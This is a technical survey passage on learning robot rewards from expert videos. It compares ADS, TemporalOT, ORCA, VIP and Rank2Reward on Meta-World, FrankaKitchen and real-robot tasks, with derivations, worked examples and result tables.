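*Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports this behavior in Meta-World's basketball task, where the robot has to pick up a ball and put it in a basket. The robot quickly learned to grasp the ball when trained with only the early part of the expert videos. With the full videos, it swept the ball out of the camera's view and moved its empty gripper to the basket.

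Even without the ball, the gripper's path looked much like the expert's. During training, the robot sometimes picked up the ball but then dropped it or failed to carry it to the basket. Those rollouts earned more reward at the beginning but much less later, so the policy learned to avoid grasping.

Their remedy, automatic discount scheduling (ADS), leaves the reward unchanged and adjusts the discount factor γ. A low γ makes later rewards count for little, so the robot concentrates on the early steps. If the robot can follow the expert for k steps, ADS sets

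γ = α^(1/k), with α = 0.2.

Every reward after step k then has a weight of at most 0.2. The value of γ is 0.85 at k = 10, 0.97 at k = 50 and 0.99 at k = 160.

To estimate k, ADS finds the most similar expert frame for each frame of the rollout and lists their positions in the video. A good rollout gives a list that mostly increases, so the score is the length of the longest increasing subsequence. The list 1, 2, 4, 2, 6, 5, 7 scores 5, because it contains 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 and no longer increasing subsequence. ADS raises k by one when the score for the first k + 1 steps is at least 90 percent of the lowest score between any two expert videos. It therefore needs at least two expert videos that are similar enough to set a useful standard.

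Liu and colleagues tested ADS on nine Meta-World tasks with ten expert videos each and no success signal. ADS had the best final success rate on seven tasks and learned faster than the other methods on every task except locking a door, where all methods did badly. It also beat fixed values of γ between 0.9 and 0.99 and schedules that raised γ at a set pace. In the basketball task, γ stopped rising while the robot learned to grasp and lift the ball, then rose again. ADS's schedule for γ also improved GAIfO on five of the nine tasks.

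Shortening the videos at first and gradually lengthening them also helped, but less than ADS. If the schedule underestimates the robot's progress, a shortened video gives no feedback on the next steps, while a low γ still gives a little. Choosing α involves a similar tradeoff. Smaller values worked better for basketball, where the hard part comes early, and larger values for an assembly task that is hardest at the end.

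ADS does not remove the flaw in the reward. For the backward button presses, the list of nearest frames is 3, 2, 1, and this wrong order gives a score of only 1, so γ would stay low. But the presses would still earn the same rewards as before.

### Matching only nearby times (TemporalOT)

Fu and colleagues' method, TemporalOT, restricts the matching itself, so that frame i of the rollout can match only expert frames i − 10 to i + 10. In the button example, a window of one frame on either side leaves the cost of the correct rollout at 0.20 and raises the cost of the backward one to 0.57. TemporalOT also makes the costs less noisy by comparing short sequences, so the cost of matching two frames is the average over that pair and the next two pairs.

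The experiments covered nine Meta-World tasks with two expert videos each, over five training runs. The target's position changed between episodes, which made the tasks harder than in the original ADS work. The success rates below are percentages.

| Task | Plain, γ = 0.99 | Plain, γ = 0.9 | ADS | TemporalOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 0.0 | 76.6 | 42.2 | 94.4 |
| Stick-push | 0.0 | 48.8 | 20.0 | 97.6 |
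| Door-open | 46.2 | 30.2 | 52.0 | 78.4 |
| Window-open | 54.0 | 22.4 | 43.6 | 55.2 |
| Push | 14.2 | 7.0 | 17.2 | 8.4 |
| Average of nine tasks | 27.8 | 35.5 | 35.9 | 61.1 |

GAIfO averaged 5.2 percent, and training on the success signal alone averaged 20.8 percent. TemporalOT used a γ of 0.9, so the fairest comparison is with plain optimal transport at the same γ, which it beat by about 26 points. ADS was hardly better on average than fixing γ at 0.9, and its results on basketball varied widely between training runs. Having only two videos and moving targets may have given ADS a poor basis for judging progress.

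TemporalOT assumes that the robot and the expert move at about the same speed. Fu and colleagues tested this by keeping only every second, third or fourth frame of the expert videos. Success on the basketball task fell from 94.4 percent to 91.8, 77.2 and 43.8 percent, respectively. Skipping frames may also remove important moments, so the difference in speed may not explain the whole drop.

Huey and colleagues used a harsher test, in which the first fifth of the video ran at normal speed and the rest ran five to ten times faster. A 100-frame video would keep all 20 frames from the first fifth but only 8 to 16 of the remaining 80. Because every expert frame must be matched to an equal share of the rollout, a close match would require the robot to spend 56 to 71 percent of its time on the first fifth of the task. TemporalOT's robots did move too slowly and often ran out of time. Widening the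 window allows more variation in speed, but it also allows matches in the wrong order again.

Dynamic time warping, an older technique, keeps the frames in order and lets the timing vary, but it does not limit how many rollout frames can match the same expert frame. Huey and colleagues show that a robot can therefore stay at an easy intermediate stage for most of the rollout and still earn a high reward.

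### Covering the frames in order (ORCA)

Huey and colleagues designed ORCA to require both the right order and complete coverage, whatever the speed. It treats each expert frame as a subgoal and converts the cost of matching it into a score between 0 and 1:

P(t, j) = exp(−λ c(t, j)),

where t is the current step of the rollout and λ, which they set to 1, controls how quickly the score falls. ORCA then calculates how well the robot has covered the first j subgoals in order by step t:

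C(t, j) = the larger of C(t − 1, j) and P(t, j) · C(t, j − 1).

The first term preserves coverage the robot has already achieved. The second multiplies the coverage of all earlier subgoals by the current match with subgoal j, so a good match yields little coverage if the robot missed earlier subgoals. For a video of N frames, the reward at step t is C(t, N − 1) · P(t, N). It is high only if the robot has covered the earlier subgoals and currently matches the last frame, so it drops if the robot finishes and then moves away.

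In the button example, pressing from left to right earns 0.22, 0.50 and 0.55, for a total of 1.27. Pressing from right to left earns 0.22, 0.33 and 0.22, or 0.78 in total. ORCA therefore penalizes the wrong order without requiring any press to happen at a particular time.

Training on ORCA from the start can still lead a robot to skip a step. In the stick-push task, which requires picking up a stick and using it to push a bottle, the robot went straight to the bottle. Its arm started near the stick, which earned it partial credit for the early subgoals. Huey and colleagues therefore used TemporalOT for the first half of training and ORCA for the second. The rewards came from images, but the policies received exact positions and, in Meta-World, the share of the episode that had passed.

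The table gives average results with a single expert video per task. The Meta-World scores are the robot's time in a successful state relative to the expert's, so finishing quickly raises the score. The humanoid scores are the number of successful steps, out of 120, in four tasks where a standing robot must move its arms.

| Reward | Meta-World, normal video | Meta-World, uneven speed | Humanoid |
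|---|---|---|---|
| Plain optimal transport | 0.47 | 0.04 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.43 | 0.11 | 6.6 |
| ORCA from the start | 0.33 | 0.49 | 62.7 |
| TemporalOT, then ORCA | 0.57 | 0.50 | 43.3 |

ORCA's advantage is clearest when the video's speed is uneven. With normal videos, it improves on plain optimal transport only after the initial training with TemporalOT. That initial training hurt performance on the humanoid tasks, where the robot learned almost nothing from TemporalOT. On those tasks, ORCA's improvement over plain optimal transport is about threefold. Huey and colleagues report a 6.6-fold improvement because they compare ORCA with TemporalOT, which scored lower than plain optimal transport.

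The results on normal videos also cast doubt on how much TemporalOT's time window helps, because plain optimal transport did slightly better without it. Huey and colleagues gave all the matching methods TemporalOT's averaged costs, so their comparison isolates the effect of the window better than the average results from Fu and colleagues do. In ablations, Fu and colleagues found that the window and the averaged costs both helped, and that the averaged costs mattered more for stick-push.

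ORCA's multiplication becomes a problem in long videos. If each of 100 subgoals has a matching cost of just 0.05, the final score is exp(−5), or less than 0.01, even though every individual match is good. Liu and colleagues raise this objection in *TimeRewarder* and add that ORCA lets a robot skip frames without penalty. The formula does penalize a skipped frame, based on the robot's closest match to it, but the penalty is small if the frame looks like others that the robot did reach. ORCA also fails if the video contains a subgoal that the robot's body cannot reach.

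### Similar starting positions

All of these repairs still rely on the distance between images, which a large robot arm can affect more than a small object does. Fu and colleagues found that a robot meant to put a brown block into a hole copied the arm's path but left the block behind. The block was almost the same color as the table, so the image network could easily miss it. On the humanoid tasks, standard image networks gave such noisy rewards that Huey and colleagues trained their own on about 9,000 images labeled with joint positions.

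A change in starting position can make the distance misleading in a similar way. Suppose the expert opens a drawer on the left side of a table, but the robot's drawer is on the right. When the robot correctly grasps the handle, its arm and the drawer are in a different part of the image than in the expert video. Moving the arm to the left, where there is nothing to open, may match the video more closely and so earn a higher reward.

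Meta-World's default settings hide this problem because the robot and the expert start from nearly identical positions. *TimeRewarder*, which shares several authors with ADS, argues that plain optimal transport and ADS exploit this similarity. Both did poorly in its tests with a wider range of starting positions. TemporalOT has an additional difficulty when the drawer is farther away, because the robot reaches it later and the expert frame that shows the same stage may lie outside the time window.

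More expert videos can help, since these methods usually take the reward from the one closest to the rollout. A better distance measure can also help. PWIL worked with a door that moved between episodes, but its image network was trained on recordings of that same task to recognize the same stage in different scenes. Recognizing stages this way is close to estimating progress directly, which removes the need to find a matching frame.

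## Distance to a goal image as reward (VIP)

Value-Implicit Pre-training (VIP) rewards a robot for getting closer to a goal image, a picture of the finished task. Like optimal transport methods, it compares images by the distance between their embeddings, but it trains the embedding so that this distance reflects how much time separates two scenes. The training videos show people doing everyday activities, never the robot or its task. In *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) aimed for a single reward that a user could apply to a new task by supplying a goal image.

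### Pulling nearby frames together

Earlier methods also used time to train embeddings. One of them is time-contrastive networks (TCN), the method that did poorly on hopping and walking in the GAIfO tests. Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, trained an image network f on groups of three frames: an anchor, a positive frame that belongs close to it and a negative frame that belongs farther away. Training aims for

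‖f(anchor) − f(positive)‖² + 0.2 < ‖f(anchor) − f(negative)‖².

In the main version, two cameras record the same event. The anchor and positive frames show the same moment from two angles, while the negative frame shows another moment of the same event. This trains the network to ignore viewpoint and represent what changes over time, such as the level of liquid in a cup. In the single-camera version, the positive frame comes from within 0.2 seconds of the anchor and the negative frame from more than 0.4 seconds away.

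Sermanet and colleagues trained a robot arm to pour beads into a cup by rewarding it for matching a single video of a person pouring liquid, frame by frame. The arm poured reliably after ten rounds of ten rollouts with the two-camera network but failed with the single-camera network, even though both networks had trained on the same hour of footage. The single-camera network was also bad at finding the matching moment in another pouring video. Its average error was 25.8 percent of the video's length, compared with 18.8 percent for the two-camera network and 28.1 percent for picking a frame at random. This is a problem for learning from existing videos, most of which come from one camera.

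Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, applied the single-camera idea on a much larger scale. They used Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of first-person video of people cooking, assembling things and socializing. Let d(i, j) be the distance between the embeddings of frames i and j. For three frames i, j and k in chronological order and a frame x from another video, the time-contrastive part of R3M's loss is

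−log [ e^(−d(i, j)) / (e^(−d(i, j)) + e^(−d(i, k)) + e^(−d(i, x))) ].

The loss falls when j moves closer to i and when k and x move farther from i. R3M's training also links frames with written descriptions of the action and penalizes large embeddings. Nair and colleagues tested R3M only as the visual input for behavior cloning, where it averaged 62 percent success on 12 simulated tasks. They left its use as a reward to future work.

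### Why these distances have local minima

Suppose we take the last frame of a clip as the goal image and reward a robot whenever its distance to that frame shrinks. This works only if the distance keeps falling as the task advances, and R3M's loss does not ensure that. For example, the network could place the four frames of a clip on a line at positions 0, −1, 2 and 3. Measured from any frame, each later frame is farther away than the one before, as the loss requires. But the distances to the last frame are 3, 4, 1 and 0, so a robot that copied the clip perfectly would lose reward on its first step.

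The mismatch arises because the published formula always uses the earliest of the three frames as the anchor, whereas the reward measures distances to the last frame. Single-camera TCN has a similar mismatch. Its training only requires frames more than 0.4 seconds from the goal to be farther from it than the goal's immediate neighbors are, so a frame from two seconds before the goal may end up closer to it than a frame from one second before. Sampling adds to the problem. If training picks three random frames from a 100-frame clip, the later two are neighbors only 3 percent of the time, so the network is rarely trained on the single-step comparisons that a reward depends on.

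A robot that follows the reward can get stuck in a local minimum, a state still far from the goal where every small move increases the distance. To look for local minima, Ma and colleagues trained VIP and time-contrastive embeddings on 100 demonstrations of opening a sliding door in a simulated kitchen. On a new demonstration, the time-contrastive distance to the last frame repeatedly rose and fell, while VIP's declined smoothly.

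### A goal-reaching problem without actions

VIP's derivation begins with the same task as the theoretical case for progress estimators, in which the reward r is −1 per step until the goal and 0 at the goal. Any clip can serve as an example, with its last frame as the goal. Ma and colleagues then ask which policy a person in the videos should follow to reach the goal quickly without straying far from the recorded behavior. Let ρ(o, a) be how often a policy takes action a when the observation is o. The problem is to maximize

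E_ρ[r] − KL(ρ ‖ ρ_video),

where the KL divergence is a measure of how much two distributions differ. Nobody can solve this directly, because ρ_video includes actions that the videos do not record.

An equivalent problem, called the dual, avoids the actions. The frequencies in ρ have to be consistent with each other: a policy can be in a situation only as often as it starts there or arrives from somewhere else. This gives one constraint per observation. The usual way to handle such constraints is to give each one a multiplier, here V(o), which depends on the observation but not on the action. Adding the constraints to the objective and regrouping gives

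(1 − γ) E_start[V(o)] + E_ρ[r + γV(o′) − V(o)] − KL(ρ ‖ ρ_video),

where o′ is the observation that follows o. For any fixed V, the best ρ is proportional to ρ_video · exp(r + γV(o′) − V(o)). Substituting it leaves

(1 − γ) E_start[V(o)] + log E_video[exp(r + γV(o′) − V(o))].

The solution is the V that minimizes this expression. Computing it requires only first frames, pairs of neighboring frames and goal frames, all of which a video contains. The derivation again assumes a deterministic task, so the next frame in the video can stand in for the effect of the unrecorded action.

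### The two terms of the loss

The multiplier V plays the role of a value function, and a second network could learn it. VIP instead defines it through the embedding φ, as minus the distance to the goal image:

V(o) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖.

Writing d(o) for that distance, the loss in VIP's published code is

(1 − γ) · d(first frame) + log average of exp(1 + γd(o′) − d(o)).

The first term pulls the first frame of a clip towards the last. At VIP's γ of 0.98, its weight is only 0.02. The second term falls when the later frame of a pair is closer to the goal than the earlier one. The exponential gives the most influence to the pairs that violate this ordering most.

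Ma and colleagues call this implicit time-contrastive learning. TCN pulls together the embeddings of frames that are close in time, whereas VIP pulls together those of the first and last frames of a clip. The comparisons between neighboring frames spread out the frames in between, though nothing directly pushes them away from the goal. Ma and colleagues prove that if −d equals the true value function, the distance shrinks at every step of an optimal path. With n steps left, the true distance is 1 + γ + … + γ^(n−1), which loses a term with each step. The proof does not show that training finds these distances.

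The formula printed in the VIP paper differs from the code, as Liu and colleagues point out in the appendix to *TimeRewarder*. The printed exponent is 1 + d(o) − γd(o′), which reverses the code's signs on both distances. The printed loss would be useless for training. It is lowest when every distance is zero and all frames share one embedding, because the average of d(o) − γd(o′) over a whole clip cannot be negative. The printed formula is probably a misprint, since the code's signs follow from the derivation.

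### A loss without a lower bound

The coded loss has a different problem: it can fall forever. Liu and colleagues prove this for a chain of states that leads to a goal. The proof is easy to follow on a clip of four frames, the last of which is the goal, with γ = 0.9. Set the distances to the true ones multiplied by a constant c:

| Frame | Steps left | Distance to goal | 1 + γd(o′) − d(o) |
|---|---|---|---|
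| 1 | 3 | 2.71c | 1 + 1.71c − 2.71c = 1 − c |
| 2 | 2 | 1.90c | 1 + 0.90c − 1.90c = 1 − c |
| 3 | 1 | c | 1 + 0 − c = 1 − c |

All three exponents are equal, so the second term of the loss is 1 − c. The first term is 0.1 × 2.71c = 0.271c. The total is 1 − 0.729c, where 0.729 is γ³. At c = 1, which gives the true distances, the loss is 0.271. At c = 10 it is −6.29, and at c = 100 it is −71.9. Training can always lower the loss by pushing the frames farther apart. With longer clips, the loss still falls as c grows, but more slowly. For 50 steps and a γ of 0.98, it is 1 − 0.36c.

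The problem comes from defining V through φ. The dual problem minimizes its expression over V, then maximizes the result over φ. Once V is a function of φ, only the maximization remains. VIP's loss is an upper bound on minus the dual expression, so lowering the loss tends to raise the expression that V should minimize.

The proof covers a simpler loss than the one used to train VIP. Ma and colleagues also penalize large weights, which could keep the distances from growing without limit. For each clip, they add three pairs of frames from other videos as negatives in the second term. For a single goal, these negatives do not help, because if all their frames are at distance c/(1 − γ) from the goal, their exponents are also 1 − c and the total loss stays the same. A real batch contains many goals, which makes this arrangement harder to achieve.

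A growing c would do little harm by itself, since it leaves the frames in the same order with the same relative spacing. Liu and colleagues found that when VIP learned a useful embedding, its distances looked roughly proportional to the true ones, and training appeared to converge. They still consider the loss hard to optimize reliably, because nothing guarantees this outcome. The scale of the reward is also arbitrary, which matters when adding a success signal of fixed size.

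### A difference reward in two parts

VIP's reward for a step is the reduction in distance to the goal image, d(o) − d(o′). This is a difference reward, with minus the distance as the measure of progress. Ma and colleagues split it into two parts:

d(o) − d(o′) = −(1 − γ)d(o′) + [d(o) − γd(o′)].

The first part is a level reward multiplied by 1 − γ. The second is potential-based shaping with the potential Φ = −d. If a step reduces the distance from 5 to 4 and γ is 0.98, the level part is −0.08 and the shaping part is 1.08, for a total of 1. If the robot stays at a distance of 4, the parts are −0.08 and 0.08, so standing still earns no reward.

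Ma and colleagues state that the shaping preserves the optimal policy, but this is the optimal policy for the level reward, not for a success signal. The level reward can favor hovering near the goal.

### Training on everyday video

For a fair comparison with R3M, Ma and colleagues used the same processed subset of Ego4D and the same type of image network, a ResNet50. This subset has about 72,000 clips of 10 to 150 frames each, or 4.3 million frames in total. Training picks a random stretch of each clip and treats its last frame as the goal. This yields a huge number of examples without labels, but many of the goals are arbitrary because a stretch may end while someone is reaching for a cup or looking around the room.

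VIP's distances still worked to some extent on robot footage. In Ma and colleagues' robot recordings, VIP's distance to the last frame rose in 24 percent of steps, compared with 32 percent for R3M and 44 percent for CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. A robot that repeated one of these recordings exactly would therefore lose reward on almost a quarter of its steps. The size of the losses also matters, and VIP's rewards included far fewer extreme values than R3M's.

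### Tests in a simulated kitchen

The main simulated tests used FrankaKitchen, where a robot arm opens doors, turns knobs and switches on lights. Three cameras filmed each of the 12 tasks, and each camera's images served as a separate test. With three random seeds, this came to 108 runs per method. In the easy setting, the gripper usually started near the object and had 50 steps to finish. In the hard setting, it started above the stove and had 100 steps. The goal image was the last frame of a successful demonstration.

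In the first test, a planning algorithm chose the robot's actions, with no learned policy. At each step, it proposed 32 sequences of 12 actions and scored them with the reward. Because the rewards are differences between consecutive steps, the intermediate terms cancel when added up, and a sequence's score depended only on how close its last image came to the goal image. The algorithm ran the sequences in the simulator itself, so it had the exact outcome of each one, which a real robot would have to predict.

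VIP solved about 30 percent of the tasks and was the only embedding to make real progress in the hard setting. When Ma and colleagues increased the number of sequences the planner evaluated, VIP's success rate rose to about 44 percent, while the other embeddings often did worse than before. More planning finds states with higher reward, so a falling success rate is a sign of reward exploitation. With several of the other embeddings, the robot's arm moved away from its position in the goal image on average, even as the planner searched for higher reward.

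Ma and colleagues then trained policies by reinforcement learning, with about 10,000 rollouts per run. Policies trained with VIP's reward succeeded 40 percent of the time overall. Policies trained with a success signal instead solved no tasks, even when they received the exact state of the simulator. VIP's reward was therefore informative enough to get learning started, but most runs still failed.

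VIP's advantage as a reward must come mainly from how its distances are arranged. Two other kinds of network trained on Ego4D did poorly as rewards, so the data alone do not explain the advantage. VIP also was not much better at recognizing what is in an image. As the visual input for behavior cloning, it averaged 53.6 percent success, against 55.9 percent for R3M and 51.2 percent for R3M without language training.

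The value-based objective seems to account for part of VIP's advantage. Ma and colleagues tested a simpler loss, the average of (r + γV(o′) − V(o))², with the same definition of V. This loss cannot fall below zero, and the true distances bring it to zero on a simple chain. It beat all the older embeddings in the easy setting but did much worse than VIP in the hard one. They attribute the gap to the missing term that pulls the first and last frames together. But the test does not isolate that term, because the simpler loss also replaces the exponential with a square.

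The quality of VIP's reward also depended on the camera angle. On 8 of the 12 tasks, the reward computed from at least one camera correlated strongly with a carefully tuned handwritten reward, but a user with a single camera might not have the right view.

### Four tasks on a real robot

On a real robot arm, Ma and colleagues used VIP to improve behavior cloning. They recorded about 20 demonstrations per task, including the robot's actions. For closing a drawer, they used 10 successful demonstrations and 20 failures. They weighted each recorded action by exp(τR), where R is VIP's reward for that step and τ controls how strongly the reward affects the weight. At τ = 0.1, the value used for three of the tasks, a step with a reward of 10 has 2.7 times the weight of a step with zero reward. Training therefore emphasizes actions that bring the scene closer to the goal image, such as picking up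 the edge of a towel.

The table shows success rates in percent over ten rollouts.

| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, plain cloning | R3M, weighted | R3M, plain cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close drawer | 100 | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Push bottle | 90 | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| Place toy melon on plate | 60 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold towel | 90 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Within each pair of columns, the image network and the demonstrations are the same, so any improvement comes from the reward. The improvement is large for VIP on all four tasks, even with only ten rollouts each. R3M's reward helped with the drawer but not with the melon or the towel. Policies trained with VIP's reward also sometimes tried again after a failed attempt, such as when the gripper missed the edge of the towel.

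VIP failed on every task when Ma and colleagues trained it without the human videos, using only that task's twenty short demonstrations, which were too few for it to learn from. The robot's safety system stopped nearly all of these rollouts. Plain behavior cloning with the same network also failed, so the network was probably too poor to guide any policy, whatever its reward.

These experiments support using VIP to judge recorded steps, but they do not show that a real robot can learn from VIP's reward by trial and error. The policies had access to the expert's actions, and the robot never collected new data during training. VIP's reward for unfamiliar situations, which matters most during practice, therefore did not affect these results.

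### Distances for navigation

Ma and colleagues suggested that VIP's objective could also work for navigation, where the goal image shows a place to reach. *VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) later tested this in simulated indoor scenes, measuring how well the predicted distances matched the order of frames on the way to a goal, on a scale from −1 to 1. The released VIP model scored 0.29 on stretches of up to 20 steps and 0.17 on stretches of up to 100. Retraining it on navigation videos raised the scores to 0.55 and 0.38, still well below the 0.82 and 0.61 of VLD's own distance model. This improvement suggests that VIP's distances depend heavily on the kind of video it learned from. In navigation, the whole view changes as the camera moves, and the goal is often out of sight.

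### Tasks that do not fit in one picture

VIP can only reward tasks that a goal image can specify. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that this excludes tasks where the robot must follow particular steps. If a robot has to shake a bottle and put it back, the scene looks the same at the end as at the start. The distance to the goal image is therefore close to zero before the robot moves, and picking up the bottle lowers the reward.

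As with optimal transport, details that are not part of the task, such as the position of the arm, can affect the distance. On the real robot, Ma and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the last frames of all the demonstrations, which should reduce the influence of such details. They tested VIP only with goal images from the same setting as the robot's task. Liu and colleagues found that the embedding became less informative when the robot was far from the scene in the goal image.

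A follow-up method, *LIV* (2023), extends VIP to goals described in words. It learns from videos with matching text, so the same model can score a frame against a goal image or a text description. *LIV* also uses the same objective to adapt the model to small sets of robot recordings, whereas Ma and colleagues kept VIP fixed.

### Mistakes that the robot cannot undo

Getting from one scene to another often takes a different amount of time than getting back. A dropped egg, for example, breaks in a moment and cannot be restored. VIP's embedding distance is the same in both directions, so using it assumes, as Ma and colleagues note, that every change is as easy to reverse as to make.

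Suppose a robot has to put an egg in a carton. The embedding of the egg in the gripper is at a distance of 5 from the embedding of the goal image and 1 from the embedding of the egg broken on the floor. These distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route, so the broken egg is at most 1 + 5 = 6 from the goal. The robot therefore loses at most 1 unit of reward for dropping the egg, no more than for an ordinary move in the wrong direction, even though the task has become impossible.

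Ma and colleagues report that the symmetry did not seem to affect VIP's performance in practice, but their tests could hardly have revealed a problem because the tasks are reversible. The 12 kitchen tasks are six pairs of opposites, such as opening and closing the microwave or turning a light on and off. A robot can also reopen a drawer or unfold a towel. Cooking, cutting and gluing would be more demanding tests.

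They suggest replacing the distance with a quasimetric, which obeys the triangle inequality but can differ by direction. The step from a whole egg to a broken one could then be short and the way back extremely long, so the broken egg could be far from the goal. However, *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (2023) cautions that simply putting quasimetrics into standard reinforcement learning algorithms may bring only minor benefits.

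## Ranking pairs of frames by time (Rank2Reward)

VIP needs a goal image, and its training loss does not fix the scale of its distances. Rank2Reward, by Yang and colleagues, uses only the order of the frames in each expert video, so it needs neither goal images nor distances. It trains a network to predict which of two frames came later, then gives the robot more reward in situations that look like later frames. The network is unreliable in situations the expert never encountered, so Rank2Reward adds a discriminator to keep the policy close to what the videos show.

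### Later frames as preferred frames

Rank2Reward ranks frames with the 1952 Bradley-Terry model. Statisticians classically use this model to estimate players' abilities from match results (reviewed in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, 2024). AI developers also use it to train chatbots on human preferences. People pick the better of two answers, and a reward model learns scores that predict their choices. Rank2Reward doesn't need people to compare frames, because it treats the later frame of each pair as the preferred one.

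Training draws two frames, i and j, from the same expert video. The network gives each frame a score u, and the model converts the two scores into a probability that i is the later frame:

P(i after j) = exp(u(i)) / [exp(u(i)) + exp(u(j))] = σ(u(i) − u(j)),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true order. This is cross-entropy, the usual loss for a classifier.

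The first formula in the Rank2Reward paper has u(j) in the numerator where u(i) belongs, so following it would train the network to score earlier frames higher. The training objective printed after it has the correct indices.

Suppose training draws frames 30 and 40 of a video, and the network currently scores them 0.4 and 1.2. The difference is 0.8, so the network gives the true order a probability of σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. The slope of the loss with respect to each score has a size of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If a training step raises the later score by 0.31 and lowers the earlier one by the same amount, the difference grows to 1.42, the probability rises to about 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22. If the network had already given the true order a probability of 0.99, the same kind of step would have moved each score by only 0.01. After many such pairs, the scores rise from the beginning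 of a video to its end.

### From scores to a reward

Only differences between scores affect the loss, a property of the Bradley-Terry model that *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) also points out for chatbot rewards. Adding 10 to every score changes no probability. Yang and colleagues use this freedom to set the score of the starting frame to 0, so the probability that a frame s comes after the start is

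p(s) = σ(u(s)).

The ranking part of the reward is log p(s). A policy that maximizes the sum of these logarithms also maximizes the product of the probabilities, which Yang and colleagues interpret as the likelihood that every state in the rollout is further along than the start. Because log p(s) is a level reward that is never positive, it favors ending an episode early when possible.

The sigmoid and the logarithm compress high scores. Raising a score from 0 to 1 increases log p from −0.69 to −0.31, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases log p by only 0.01. A robot may therefore gain much more reward from the early stages of a task than from the late ones. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) describes this imbalance in earlier video rewards generally. In a furniture assembly task, these rewards often gave too much weight to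 picking up a leg and too little to inserting it into its hole and tightening it. The paper attributes this to rewards that ignore which subtask comes next, but the compression in log p would also shift weight toward the early stages.

The loss does not set a common zero point for scores across videos, because both frames of a pair always come from the same video. One video's scores could run from 0 to 5 and another's from 10 to 15 without changing the loss. A network tends to give similar images similar scores, which should keep the videos roughly aligned. The zero point also affects the strength of the reward. If a video's scores run from 0 to 4, log p rises by 0.68 over the task. If they run from −5 to −1, it rises by 3.69.

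### High scores in places the expert never visited

The network is trained only on frames from expert videos. Its scores for other images may be wrong, yet reinforcement learning pushes the agent toward any state with a high score. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated maze that has two walls, where the state is the agent's position in the plane. The agent must get from the top left to the bottom right, and 20 expert demonstrations show the way around the walls.

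The trained ranking rises along the demonstrated route, but it also assigns high values to regions that no expert entered, so an agent that always moves toward higher-ranked positions may not reach the goal. The training data could not correct these values because the frame pairs only show the order of points on the route.

A similar mistake can occur with images. Liu and colleagues used Rank2Reward to score a failed rollout in which a robot moved as if opening a window but never touched the handle. The scores were too high because the rollout resembled a successful attempt.

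### A penalty for leaving the expert's distribution

Yang and colleagues respond by penalizing the policy for visiting states that the expert rarely or never visits. Let d_π(s) be how often the policy visits state s, and d_e(s) how often the expert does. The policy should maximize

E_π[log p(s)] − α · KL(d_π ‖ d_e),

where α sets the weight of the penalty. By definition, the KL divergence is the policy's average of log(d_π(s)/d_e(s)). Both terms are therefore averages over the states that the policy visits, and they combine into one:

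E_π[log p(s) + α · log(d_e(s)/d_π(s))].

The expression in brackets can serve as a reward for each state, except that nobody knows the two frequencies. A discriminator D supplies their ratio. With the expert labeled 1, its ideal output is d_e/(d_e + d_π). Dividing this by 1 − D gives d_e/d_π. The final reward is

r(s) = log p(s) + α · [log D(s) − log(1 − D(s))].

The table works this out for three states with α = 1.

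| State | Score u | log p | Expert's visits relative to policy's | Discriminator term | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | −0.69 | 1 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Halfway along the expert's route | 1 | −0.31 | 1 | 0 | −0.31 |
| Dead end with a spurious high score | 4 | −0.02 | 1/100 | −4.61 | −4.62 |

On the ranking alone, the dead end would be the best place to stay. With the discriminator, it is by far the worst.

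If the robot could choose freely how often to visit each state, it would maximize this objective by making d_π proportional to d_e · p^(1/α). It would visit the same states as the expert but spend relatively more time in the later ones. With α = 1 and scores from 0 to 4, the ratio of time spent at the last frame to time spent at the first would be about 2 times the expert's. With α = 0.25, it would be about 15 times the expert's. Rank2Reward is therefore almost pure imitation when α is large, while a small α leaves the policy freer to exploit bad scores.

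The ranking network learns from the expert videos before the robot starts practicing, then stays fixed. During practice, the discriminator learns to tell expert frames from frames in the robot's stored experience, while the policy learns from the combined reward. The stored experience includes frames from older versions of the policy, so the ratio in the derivation holds only approximately. But these older frames are useful because they keep the discriminator training on dead ends that the current policy no longer visits.

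In the maze, the discriminator was of limited use before the policy had trained, because it gave higher values to the whole right half, with slight gradations near the places that random movement could reach. During training, it learned to separate the demonstrated route from everything else. Multiplying its output by the ranking then gave a reward that rose along the route and was low elsewhere. However, the discriminator can learn to reject a region only after the robot has been there or somewhere similar.

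This discriminator, unlike GAIfO's, receives a single state, so by itself it could not distinguish opening a drawer from closing it. The ranking supplies the direction by scoring the open drawer higher than the closed one.

### Eight simulated tasks

Yang and colleagues tested Rank2Reward on eight Meta-World tasks with randomized starting states. They trained policies from images with DrQ-v2 for 1.5 million steps and averaged results over three training runs, with ten test episodes each time. A frozen R3M network processed the images.

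Yang and colleagues compared Rank2Reward with several adversarial methods, an inverse dynamics method, single-camera TCN and ROT. They removed behavior cloning from ROT because Rank2Reward has no access to the expert's actions, which left a plain optimal-transport reward. They also tested the ranking without the discriminator.

| Task | Rank2Reward against the best alternative |
|---|---|
| Hammer, drawer-open, button-press, assembly | Clearly better |
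| Reach, door-close | About equal |
| Push, door-open | Worse than optimal transport |

The most informative comparison is with AIRL, an adversarial method whose reward is log D − log(1 − D). Rank2Reward's discriminator term is the same when α = 1, so the main difference between the two methods is the ranking. Rank2Reward was clearly better than AIRL on the four tasks in the first row and comparable or slightly better on reach, push and door-open. It also beat the ranking alone on the four first-row tasks, so both parts of the reward contributed there.

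Yang and colleagues measured performance by the return from Meta-World's handwritten reward, which gives partial credit for approaching or grasping an object. A higher return therefore does not always mean more completed tasks. Three training runs are also few, because in this field the same method can succeed in one run and fail in the next.

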